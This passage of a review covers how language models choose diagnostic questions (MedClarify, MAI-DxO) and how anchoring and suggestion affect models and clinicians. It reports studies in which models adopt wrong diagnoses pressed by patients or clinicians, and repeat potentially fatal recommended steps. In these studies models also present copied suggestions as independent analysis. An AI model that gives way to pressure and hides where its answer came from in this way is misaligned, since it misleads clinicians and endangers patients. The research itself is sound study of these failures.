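| Feature asked about | Chance of "yes" | A after "yes" | A after "no" | Expected gain | Right diagnosis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In 90% of A, 20% of B | 62% | 87% | 16% | 0.39 bits | 86% |
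| In 80% of A, 75% of B | 78% | 62% | 55% | 0.0025 bits | 60% |
| In no A, 10% of B | 4% | 0% | 63% | 0.05 bits | 64% |

The second feature is typical of both diseases, and A remains more likely whatever the patient answers. The third would settle the diagnosis if present, but it rarely is. Unlike a likelihood ratio, the expected gain also depends on how likely each answer is.

The calculation covers only the diseases on the list, so a question can score well by separating two wrong candidates. It also gives telling a heart attack from gastritis the same value as telling apart two mild rashes when the probabilities are the same, whereas a clinician would ask about the heart attack first. If the model gets the frequencies wrong, it will confidently ask the wrong question. Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help, since extra questions in the *CLIMB* interviews mostly added wrong diagnoses.

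### MedClarify: questions against the leading disease

Wong, Heesen and colleagues (2026), in *MedClarify*, built a system that interviews patients in this way. Each round has four steps:

1. The model lists five candidates and gives each a confidence score.
2. For each of the four lower-ranked diseases, it writes a question meant to eliminate the leading disease and confirm that rival. A fifth, exploratory question looks for diseases that aren't on the list.
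3. The model predicts how the list would change after a "yes" and after a "no" to each question, and a program uses the predictions to score the questions.
4. The system asks the question with the highest score and updates the confidence scores by Bayes' rule.

The procedure stops after ten questions, or earlier if one disease is far enough ahead. The second step applies contrastive prompting to questions instead of diagnoses. This step should also work against anchoring, since four of the five questions are meant to overturn the current favorite. The fifth gives a disease that is missing from the list some chance of being added.

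The score for each question is

score = 0.5 × IG + 0.35 × Div + 0.15 × Con

IG stands for information gain, although it differs from the usual formula in one respect. It gives "yes" and "no" a weight of one half each, however likely they are:

IG = H(now) − ½ H(after yes) − ½ H(after no)

This can reverse the ranking of questions. For the three features in the table above, IG would be 0.38, −0.01 and 0.49. The rare feature now comes first, even though 96% of patients would say "no" to it. The correct formula never gives a negative expected gain.

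Div is higher when the two answers would lead to diseases in different chapters of ICD-11, the successor to ICD-10. Wong and colleagues included it so that one question could rule out a whole group of related diseases. But many confusable diseases are in the same chapter. Myocarditis and myocardial infarction are both diseases of the circulatory system, so a question that separates them perfectly still scores low on Div. Con is higher when confidence remains spread over several diseases after the answer. It encourages the system to keep looking, which counteracts the first term.

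The researchers tested the system on 469 cases from three sets: image quizzes from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (without the images), MedQA, and MediQ, a set for testing models that ask questions. They hid everything except the patient's age, sex and main symptom. A second model played the patient and answered from the full record, including test results. The main tests used Llama 3.3 70B, and the figures below show how often its first-ranked diagnosis was correct.

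| Method | Journal quizzes | MediQ | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 8.7% | 26.0% | 15.2% |
| Ordinary follow-up questions | 28.0% | 41.2% | 44.3% |
| MedClarify | 36.1% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| Full record, no questions | 36.8% | 50.4% | 49.9% |

MedClarify came close to the accuracy that the same model reached with the full record. Accuracy averaged 26.9 points higher than with no questions, which removes about a third of the errors. (The paper's introduction gives a 48% reduction, but these scores support the 32.3% in its discussion.) Ordinary questions account for 21.2 of those points, and choosing the questions more carefully added the other 5.7, or about 27 more correct diagnoses among the 469 cases.

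In one case, a 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. The ordinary method's questions were mostly about his heart, lungs and legs, and led to a wrong diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. MedClarify's questions were whether the pain spread to his back and whether he had vomited or been drinking, and led to the correct diagnosis, acute pancreatitis.

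The 5.7 points reflect more than the scoring rule. The ordinary method used a single prompt that asked for a question to rule out the current candidates. MedClarify drafted five questions and simulated two answers to each, which takes at least 16 model calls per round, including the initial list. It also carried its confidence scores forward by Bayes' rule. The study describes a version that scored questions by entropy alone and lacked the Bayesian update. It says this version did worse but doesn't report its accuracy. No version replaced the refuting questions with ones that try to confirm the leading disease, which would have been the most useful test of the contrastive step.

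MedClarify's stated confidence was also closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.16 compared with 0.37 for ordinary questions. This matters for premature closure because the system uses its confidence to decide when to stop. But MedClarify may help better models less. On MediQ, GPT-5.1's accuracy rose only from 48.1% to 50.4%, a difference of about three cases. The simulated patients also gave clear answers, whereas real patients are often unsure or contradict themselves.

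### MAI-DxO: a panel with a built-in skeptic

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, pursues the same aim through prompts, without a scoring formula. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had one model play five physicians:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diseases in order and updates their probabilities after each finding.
- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate the leading diseases.
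- Dr. Challenger looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship argues for cheaper tests and vetoes expensive ones that would reveal little.
- Dr. Checklist checks that the panel's reasoning is consistent and that the tests exist.

After a discussion, the panel asks questions, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis.

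The researchers tested the panel on 304 difficult conference cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, converted into a kind of interview. The panel starts with two or three sentences about the patient. Another model, the gatekeeper, has the whole case file and reveals a finding only when the panel requests it. If the panel orders a test that isn't in the file, the gatekeeper generates a result that fits the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis. Another model grades the final answer, and a program adds up the cost of the visits and tests.

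| Who made the diagnosis | Accuracy | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3 and a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were generalists with a median of 12 years of experience. They worked alone on the 56 newest cases and could not look anything up. The best physician got 41% right. The test was unusually hard, since a generalist would normally refer such a patient to a specialist.

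With o3, a single panel's accuracy gain of 3.3 points could be due to chance. The savings are clearer, since a panel with a budget was about as accurate as o3 alone for less than a third of the price. So for a strong model, the main benefit of choosing questions and tests carefully was avoiding unnecessary tests. Weaker models gained more accuracy, and the average gain across all models was 11 points. Nori and colleagues think the weaker models had considered too few diseases, and so never ordered the tests that would have revealed the right one.

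Ordering tests one at a time also saved money. On the 56 newest cases, the panel got 83.9% right either way, but the cost per case was $3,991 with single orders and $5,084 with batches. A panel that waits for each result can skip tests that the result has made unnecessary.

An updated version of the study, mainly using GPT-5, appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* that MAI-DxO diagnosed 83.2% of the 304 difficult cases correctly. Physicians got 36.1% right with reference works and the internet, and 22.3% without. On 325 emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians 46.8%. But GPT-5 alone solved 78.9% of the difficult cases, so the panel accounted for only about four points of MAI-DxO's 47-point lead over physicians with references. Without a budget, the panel spent $5,431 per case, compared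 with $4,725 for physicians. With a tight budget, it spent $1,303 and was still right in 79.6% of cases.

Every patient in the difficult set had a disease. A system that keeps testing until it finds something would do well there, but might diagnose diseases in healthy people. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO alongside ordinary care at a Boston hospital, which should give a better idea of how often that happens.

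It isn't known how much Dr. Challenger contributes. Nori and colleagues read cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They found that the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed course, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression. They credit Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger together for this, but none of the versions they tested removes only Dr. Challenger. Comparing GPT-5 with and without the whole panel can't isolate its contribution either.

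Their main example is better evidence for a different role, Dr. Hypothesis. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other tests for $3,431, and got the diagnosis wrong. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility that the patient had been exposed to a poison in the hospital. The panel asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and the panel reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

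There is reason to expect some benefit from Dr. Challenger, because it can propose a test and use the result to settle a disagreement. The critic in Almasoud's experiment had to attack every diagnosis and lowered accuracy badly, but it could only argue about the evidence already available.

A published transcript shows Dr. Challenger's part in the case of a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel first favored IgG4-related disease, an immune disorder that causes swelling and scarring in many organs. Dr. Challenger warned that bone involvement would point to Erdheim-Chester disease, a rare blood cancer, but agreed that a cheap blood test for IgG4 should come first. The result was normal, so the panel made Erdheim-Chester disease its leading diagnosis and ordered X-rays of the leg bones and a biopsy. The biopsy found the cells that the panel had said would prove the diagnosis.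 The panel switched because of the blood test, which Dr. Test-Chooser might well have ordered without any challenge. The blood test and biopsy results were not in the original case file; the gatekeeper, which had access to the correct diagnosis, made them up.

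## When a clinician or patient suggests the diagnosis

People often tell a model what they think the diagnosis is. A clinician may paste in a working list of possible diagnoses, and a patient may have settled on a disease they read about online. A model can anchor on these suggestions just as it can on a misleading first finding.

Ignoring suggestions would also be a mistake, because a competent clinician's opinion is evidence. Suppose a model considers disease A three times as likely as disease B, and a clinician says the patient has B. If clinicians name B for 60% of patients with B and 15% of patients with A, the opinion has a likelihood ratio of 4 in favor of B. The odds become 4 to 3 for B, so the model should switch to B. The shift should be smaller if the clinician relied on the same findings as the model. Most tests use only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion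 would do well on them.

### Wrong suggestions in exam questions

*Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024) introduced BiasMedQA, an early test of this kind built from 1,273 US medical licensing questions. The researchers wrote seven versions of each question, each with an added sentence that favored a wrong answer by imitating a different human bias. One version told the model that it had recently diagnosed a similar patient with the wrong disease. Another said that most of its colleagues believed the wrong answer. The model had to reply with a single letter.

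GPT-4 answered 72.7% of the original questions correctly, and adding a biased sentence lowered its accuracy by an average of 5.1 percentage points. GPT-3.5 started at 49.7% and dropped 17.8 points, and Llama 2 70B dropped 20.1. The sentence about colleagues lowered accuracy the most, by 14.0 points for GPT-4. Telling GPT-4 that it had previously been confident in the wrong answer lowered its accuracy by only 0.2 points.

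The researchers tried three debiasing prompts. The first warned the model about the bias, the second showed it a question answered wrongly because of the bias, and the third added a question answered correctly despite the bias. The warning raised average accuracy by 3.5 to 6.5 points in five of the six models. The third prompt worked best for GPT-4 but lowered Llama 2's accuracy by 4.1 points, and PaLM 2 refused nearly all the prompts that contained examples.

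With the third prompt, GPT-4 averaged 75.2% on the biased questions, more than it scored on the original ones. The examples therefore probably helped it with exam questions in general, and a fair test would add them to the original questions too. The warnings also had an unrealistic advantage, because each was written for the bias in the question. For instance, the recent-patient version came with a warning that recent cases should not overshadow individual assessment.

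Those models are now old, but in *HALF*, Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025) ran the same questions on newer ones. The first row below shows accuracy on the original questions, and the other rows show the change in percentage points after adding a sentence about a wrong answer, X.

| Added sentence, in short | o4-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 86.3% | 87.5% | 77.5% |
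| Most of your colleagues think it is X | −0.2 | −5.3 | −4.6 | −19.9 |
| Doctors most often diagnose this as X | −3.4 | −4.5 | −9.2 | −25.1 |
| You were confident that it was X | −3.2 | −4.9 | −3.1 | −10.5 |
| You recently diagnosed a similar patient with X | −1.7 | −4.2 | −5.0 | −10.0 |
| Your hospital has used X for ten years | −2.3 | −3.0 | −9.8 | −13.3 |
| The patient is convinced that it is X | −0.4 | −3.6 | −4.1 | −12.0 |
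| Herbal remedies for X are common in the patient's culture | −2.2 | −4.6 | −7.0 | −10.1 |
| Average of the seven | −1.9 | −4.3 | −6.1 | −14.4 |

The most resistant model, o4-mini, was also the only reasoning model. Medical knowledge alone doesn't seem to protect a model, since GPT-4.1 answered far more of the original questions correctly than GPT-4, but its accuracy fell slightly more when the biased sentences were added. Some of these drops in accuracy may reflect reasonable trust in a false statement. If doctors really did diagnose most such patients with X, that would be useful to know, and the model can't check whether it's true.

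Who suggests an answer can influence a model more than the reasons given for it. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added a misleading sentence to 8,627 questions, either a bare assertion of a wrong answer or an invented clinical claim supporting it. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after the bare assertion and 21% after the invented claim. Compared with no suggestion, attributing the assertion to an authority raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose that answer by 71 percentage points, while attributing it to the patient raised it by 4.

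### Patients who insist on a diagnosis

Real patients can repeat a belief and describe their symptoms in a way that supports it. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) simulated such patients with GPT-4o mini in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, again using the 1,273 licensing questions. Ordinary patients described the case neutrally, while biased patients believed one of the wrong answers, stressed the findings that fit it and played down the rest without leaving any out. After three rounds of conversation, the model chose from four options.

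The researchers also tested a remedy in which a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the final choice.

| Model holding the conversation | Same model decides, ordinary patient | Same model decides, biased patient | o1-mini decides, ordinary patient | o1-mini decides, biased patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 85.2% | 72.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 81.0% | 75.5% |
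| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 78.5% | 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 78.5% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 78.3% | 65.8% |

With biased patients, between 46.7% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) and 81.0% (GPT-3.5) of a model's wrong answers matched the patient's belief. Zuo and colleagues compare this with 33.3%, the rate expected from picking at random among the three wrong options. That baseline is too low, because they deliberately gave the patient the most plausible wrong option, which a model would probably choose more often anyway. The drop in accuracy is better evidence. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing, and it ended about 61% of all consultations with the patient's wrong diagnosis.

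Handing the decision to o1-mini helped every model except GPT-4o. The paper describes this as recovering roughly 90% to 140% of the accuracy those five models lost to bias, but much of the gain came from o1-mini being better at the questions in general. It still lost 5.5 to 14.8 points when the patient was biased, compared with its own results for ordinary patients. It lost only 2.1 points when it held the conversation itself, so some of the patient's bias seems to have reached it through the weaker models' conversations.

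Changing the prompt helped less. Telling the model to consider all relevant medical aspects raised every model's accuracy with biased patients by 2.5 to 5.5 points. Telling it to look for bias, or to separate objective facts from the patient's opinions, raised accuracy for some models and lowered it for others. Perhaps a model can broaden its list of possible diagnoses more easily than it can tell a biased description from an accurate one.

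All of these models are old too, but *The Patient Is Always Right* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in newer ones. In 1,391 cases given to nine models, a simulated patient argued for a wrong diagnosis over three turns without adding any findings. The models adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations on average, rising to 32.1% when it was a close alternative to the correct one. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the close alternative in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the patient claimed to have an invented disease, such as "Vorliera syndrome", Gemma 3 27B accepted it half the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 2.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 never.

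Even when the patient named no disease, mild doubt repeated over the three turns changed the leading diagnosis in 65.0% of conversations on average. When the patient suggested a close alternative, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations, and more than half of those changes were to a third disease. Switching to a third disease is almost the opposite of anchoring, because the model drops its own diagnosis without adopting the patient's.

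Some of these changes did no harm, because the first diagnosis was often wrong in the harder half of the cases. But on the licensing questions, suggesting the close alternative lowered accuracy by 11.3 to 31.9 points, and by about 12 for the two newest models. The researchers turned inference-time reasoning off, so the models might do better with it on.

Results also depend on the task. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Frontier Models Using Persona-Driven Challenge* reports that five leading models gave in to only 7.1% of challenges to a treatment recommendation. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (2026) found that ten models changed their answers more readily on clear multiple-choice questions than on ambiguous diagnostic cases, so tests based on exam questions may overstate how often models give in during open-ended diagnosis.

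### Content steering

Clinicians often share a whole list of candidates and a plan. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, studied how this affects a model's own list. They used 61 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between January 2024 and January 2026, leaving out the physicians' discussion. They tested 21 configurations of eight models, some of which differed only in the amount of inference-time reasoning. Each configuration answered every case 20 times under each of three conditions:

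- The model received only the case.
- It also received an expert's list of candidates, which included the correct disease, and the expert's recommended next steps.
- It also received a flawed version of this advice. The researchers removed the correct disease from the list and replaced the next steps with ones that an inexperienced clinician might suggest.

The prompt told the model to analyze the case independently and not to mimic the clinician. Even so, the models took up much of what they read. Lopez and colleagues call this content steering, a model's uptake of a clinician's diagnoses or plans into output presented as its own analysis. A model and a clinician may also think of the same disease separately, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that was there from the start:

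steering = share of the clinician's items in the model's answer after seeing them − share in its answer to the case alone

Steering for the expert's diagnoses ranged from 10.6 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro on its low reasoning setting to 48.5 for the non-reasoning version of Qwen3 80B. GPT-4o shifted similarly with lists that real clinicians wrote in an earlier trial, *From Tool to Teammate*.

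Content steering is harder to notice than open agreement because the answer doesn't show where the diagnosis came from. In the cases Linzmayer and Elhadad examined, GPT-5.4's visible answer left out the bare assertion 87% of the time, and 61% of those answers had adopted the wrong option. A clinician could mistake such an answer for an independent second opinion when it is partly based on the clinician's own suggestion.

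### Why the gain is partly copying

The expert's list raised the share of answers that included the correct disease by 20.4 points on average, and the gain was reliable in all 21 configurations. The flawed list lowered that share by 5.4 points on average, and the loss was reliable in 14 of them. The largest drop was 29.8 points, for GPT-4o, while Gemini 3 Pro on its high setting had no drop.

The expert's list contained the correct disease, so a model could improve simply by copying from it, and these averages don't establish that sharing a list does far more good than harm. Without any advice, GPT-5 with reasoning off included the correct disease 75.5% of the time. If it had copied the correct disease from the expert's list in half of the remaining cases, its score would have risen to about 88% without any better understanding of the patient. Lopez and colleagues acknowledge that their design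 can't separate copying from reasoning. One way to separate them would be to check whether models adopt the correct disease more often than equally plausible wrong ones on the same list.

Copying also adds little for the clinician, who already had the correct disease on the list. A second opinion is most useful when the clinician has missed the correct disease, and sharing the list then made the models less likely to name it. After seeing the expert's list, all 21 configurations did rank the correct disease first more often, which could help a clinician choose among candidates. But the expert's next steps may have contributed to this improvement, since they included tests that confirm the diagnosis and so could hint at the disease.

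The average loss of 5.4 points may understate the risk from a mistaken clinician. The flawed list left out the right answer but came with no argument for a wrong one, and a model could return up to seven diseases, so it had room for the clinician's candidates as well as its own.

More reasoning reduced the loss in some models. GPT-5 lost 10.4 points with reasoning off and between 1.7 and 4.4 points on its higher reasoning settings. Qwen3's loss fell from 11.7 to 3.9 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no consistent trend.

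### Arguing with the model

The researchers then tested open disagreement. They took answers that included the correct disease and asked the model to choose the likeliest one on its list. If it chose wrongly, a simulated clinician argued for the correct disease. If it chose correctly, the clinician argued for a wrong disease that the journal's experts had found hard to dismiss. Each argument came with five supporting reasons. The two scores are

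corrigibility = wrong choices changed to the correct disease / all wrong choices

resilience = correct choices kept / all correct choices

An ideal model would score 100% on both. The last three columns below, calculated from these scores, show how often the model would end up with the correct diagnosis if the clinician were right in 20%, 50% or 80% of disagreements and the model were right in the rest.

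| Model | Corrigibility | Resilience | Clinician right in 20% | In 50% | In 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 3.0% | 22% | 52% | 81% |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 25.4% | 39% | 59% | 80% |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 54.3% | 61% | 70% | 80% |
| GPT-5, more reasoning | 26.3% | 93.8% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| Qwen3 80B, reasoning | 11.9% | 93.4% | 77% | 53% | 28% |

GPT-4o agreed with almost any argument, so its final answer mostly repeated the clinician's. With more reasoning, GPT-5 resisted bad advice more often (its resilience rose from 54.3% to 93.8%) but accepted good advice less often (its corrigibility fell from 86.4% to 26.3%). By this calculation, reasoning helps GPT-5 only if the clinician is right in fewer than about 40% of disagreements. A specialist might therefore get better results with reasoning off, and a trainee with it on.

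With more reasoning, GPT-5 changed its mind less often but more selectively. It was 4.2 times as likely to accept a correct argument as a wrong one, compared with 1.9 times without reasoning, so a change was better evidence that the clinician was right. Part of the fall in corrigibility may come from the cases themselves, since those that GPT-5 still gets wrong after reasoning may be harder to correct. *Overalignment in Frontier LLMs* (2026) found a different weakness in reasoning models, which often constructed justifications for wrong suggestions made with authority.

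Supporting reasons affected models differently. GPT-5 without reasoning gave up a correct diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the clinician gave reasons for a wrong one, and 16.5% of the time when the clinician only named the wrong disease. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, giving up a correct diagnosis 42.9% of the time with reasons and 73.9% without them. Lopez and colleagues suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare statement as a clinician's authoritative judgment. This explanation fits Linzmayer and Elhadad's result for GPT-5.4 better than it fits the result for GPT-5, so it is unlikely to hold for every model.

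Nearly all the models were more likely to accept a plausible wrong disease than an implausible one. Even so, GPT-4o gave up the correct diagnosis 78.5% of the time when the suggested disease was one that no expert would have listed.

### Telling the model that the clinician may be wrong

Lopez and colleagues tested two prompts, separately and together, on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One described the user as an inexperienced clinician prone to omissions and errors. The other added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's message.

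The flawed list had reduced how often GPT-5 included the correct disease from 75.5% to 65.1%. Either prompt, or both together, eliminated this loss and Gemini's smaller one. Claude also recovered, and it did slightly better with the statement of uncertainty than without any advice (73.0% compared with 70.5%). None of the prompts reduced the benefit of the expert's list, so a hospital could add the statement to every message automatically, without relying on clinicians to know when they are wrong.

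The prompts were less successful at getting the correct disease to the top of the list. After the flawed advice, they barely raised how often GPT-5 and Gemini ranked it first, if at all. Claude's rate rose from 35.9% to between 40.3% and 43.0%. The researchers didn't use these prompts in the disagreement test, so it is unknown whether a model told to distrust the clinician would still accept a correct argument.

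Another limit was that the prompts did less to prevent the most dangerous next steps. Clinicians had rated 246 of the flawed next steps by how badly they could hurt a patient. Averaged over the three models, the prompts reduced the share of mildly harmful steps that a model repeated in at least one of its 20 answers from 53.1% to 20.7%. For steps that could cause death, the share fell only from 29.6% to 23.5%. GPT-5 repeated 40.7% of these potentially fatal steps at least once without a special prompt, and between 37.0% and 51.9% with one.

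### Keeping only what the model repeats

A model often repeats a clinician's bad recommendation in some answers but not others. The researchers therefore tested a filter that asks the same question 20 times and keeps only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Across all 21 configurations, the filter reduced the share of potentially fatal steps that got through from 32.1% to 5.3%, and of moderately harmful ones from 54.6% to 23.0%. It kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and removed 20.5%.

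These reductions look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the figures before filtering count any step that appeared at least once in 20 answers. A step with a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20. A clinician who asked only once would usually not see such a step, even without the filter.

Voting can also make a consistent error worse. The filter almost always removes a harmful step that appears in 30% of answers, but it keeps a step that appears in 70% of answers about 95% of the time, so the clinician is more likely to see that step than if they had asked the model only once. This matters most for the models that copy most reliably. Even after filtering, GPT-4o kept 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps and Llama 3.3 70B kept 33.3%.

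### Asking the model first

For models that agree too easily, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's list of diagnoses before sharing one's own. They didn't test this as a remedy, but the first list can't be affected by advice the model hasn't received. The model can still change its answer if the clinician then replies. In the disagreement test, GPT-4o dropped 97% of the correct answers it had already given.

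Challenging a model's answer may even be riskier than sharing a view at the start. In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 500 general medical questions, over 1.2 million trials. Models accepted a false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question, and in 6.99% when the user raised it after a correct answer. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the second excludes questions that the model got wrong at first. When the user challenged an answer, the odds that the model accepted the false claim were 2.62 times as high if the user claimed to be a physician rather than a layperson.

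Invented evidence presented with the question raised the rate from 1.99% with no source to 3.08% with several. Presented after the model had answered, it lowered the rate from 8.69% to 5.67%. The models' written reasoning suggests that they examined the evidence more closely once they had an answer to compare it with.

Saving the model's first list and comparing it with the clinician's own therefore seems safer than asking the model to reconsider. A clinician who wants to discuss a disagreement could ask the model for a test that would distinguish the two diagnoses.

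## When the model's answer anchors the clinician

The model's answer can also influence the clinician. A physician who sees "pulmonary embolism" on the screen before forming a view may ask about leg swelling and long flights, but never ask the questions that would have suggested pneumonia. Another physician may correctly diagnose pneumonia, then abandon the diagnosis because the model disagrees. The second error is easier to measure because an experiment can record the physician's diagnosis before and after the model's advice.

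### Harmful and useful changes of mind

Researchers usually measure automation bias by counting how often wrong advice leads people to abandon a correct judgment they had made on their own. A clinician who switches from a wrong diagnosis to the model's correct one has also followed advice, but the model is meant to help in this way. To tell the two kinds of switch apart, a study has to record the clinician's first answer, the model's answer and the clinician's final answer.

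In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded all three. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 exam questions alone. After each one, they saw the answer from CORA, a language-model system that cites passages from guidelines and a textbook, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, covers the 219 decisions in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

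| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Physician ended right | Physician ended wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 110 (useful change) | 61 |
| Right | Wrong | 31 | 17 (automation bias) |

The physicians accepted 64% of the corrections they needed and gave up 35% of the correct answers that CORA contradicted. By these counts, CORA's answer was correct in six of the 23 harmful changes the paper reports, so wrong advice can't explain those six.

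Deferring to CORA was sensible on average. CORA was right in 171 of the 219 disagreements, so a physician who always deferred would have got 78% right, whereas these physicians got 64%. Ignoring CORA would have prevented the 17 errors but left the 110 uncorrected. However, the study had no group that reconsidered its answers without help, so a second look may account for some of the improvement.

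The rate of automation bias also depends on the denominator. Those 17 errors are 35% of the 48 occasions when the physician was right and CORA was wrong, but 2% of all 736 decisions. The figures also vary widely in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). Its image model displayed a wrong prediction in 120 of 5,264 readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. But only 12 readings met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. Accuracy fell after AI assistance in 32 readings, so the pathologist must have been wrong without the AI too in at least 61 of the 93.

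A clinician and a model can make the same mistake separately because the same findings mislead both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen family physicians held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant based on GPT-4o produced suggestions during every consultation but displayed them in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the physician could see it and 38.8% if not. Automation bias could account for only the 17-point difference, which could also be due to chance. Seeing the suggestions raised the physicians' top-3 accuracy from 62.3% to 74.6%.

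Counting overturned answers misses errors of omission, in which a clinician overlooks a disease because the system didn't mention it. It also can't detect anchoring in a clinician who reads the model's answer first, since there is no earlier judgment to overturn.

### Tumor-cell estimates under time pressure

Anchoring is easier to measure when the answer is a number. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images of stained tissue. The experts did this first without AI and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. Each time, they worked under time pressure on half of the images. The results therefore apply to estimating a quantity, not to choosing between diseases.

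The AI improved the estimates overall. But in 38 of 560 cases (7%), an expert who had been right without the AI gave a wrong estimate after inaccurate AI advice. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those for which the AI was accurate, so it doesn't show how often experts follow bad advice. Some of the reversals might also have happened without the AI, because an expert may not give the same estimate twice.

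A common measure of anchoring on a number is the weight of advice:

weight = (F − I) / (A − I)

where I is the expert's initial estimate, A the AI's and F the final one. An expert who first says 40%, sees the AI's 60% and settles on 50% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Ignoring it would give 0 and adopting it completely would give 1. Rosbach and colleagues used a statistical model based on the same idea of averaging. They found that the AI's estimate influenced the final answer almost as much as the expert's own first estimate did, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

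They interpret this as a moderate anchoring effect. But they note that giving independent, well-meant advice a weight of about 50% is generally rational, and that people usually give it only about 30%. An even split is therefore weak evidence of bias. The increase under time pressure is more suggestive of bias, because the AI doesn't become more accurate when the expert is in a hurry. But hurried experts made worse estimates on their own, which gave them a reason to rely on the AI more. More experienced experts relied on it less.

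### When the outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, July 2026) tested whether physicians stop trusting a wrong classification once they see what happens to their patients. It reports two experiments with a total of 223 physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

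The classification was meaningless. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whichever label they had. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labeled highly sensitive | Labeled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
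| Experiment 1: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The label changed physicians' treatment rates by 0.91 and 0.95 standard deviations in the two experiments, and their ratings by 0.70 and 0.69. These are medium to large effects by psychologists' usual standards. In the first experiment, physicians' ratings of the AI's reliability didn't predict how much the label affected their treatment decisions.

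One likely reason is that the label also determined what evidence the physicians collected. In the first experiment, they left only about three of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show what happened without the drug. But this can't be the full explanation, because in the second experiment they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, and roughly 13 would have recovered without the drug. They still gave the useless drug an average rating of 47 for that group.

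The experiments had no comparison group that saw the same labels from a human expert, and none that saw no labels, so it is unclear how much the AI itself mattered. The physicians also had no other information about the patients and no warning that the classification might be experimental. The experiments concern response to treatment, so they are only indirect evidence about diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis could persist in a similar way if it determines which tests a clinician orders.

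### Correct and wrong advice from a language model

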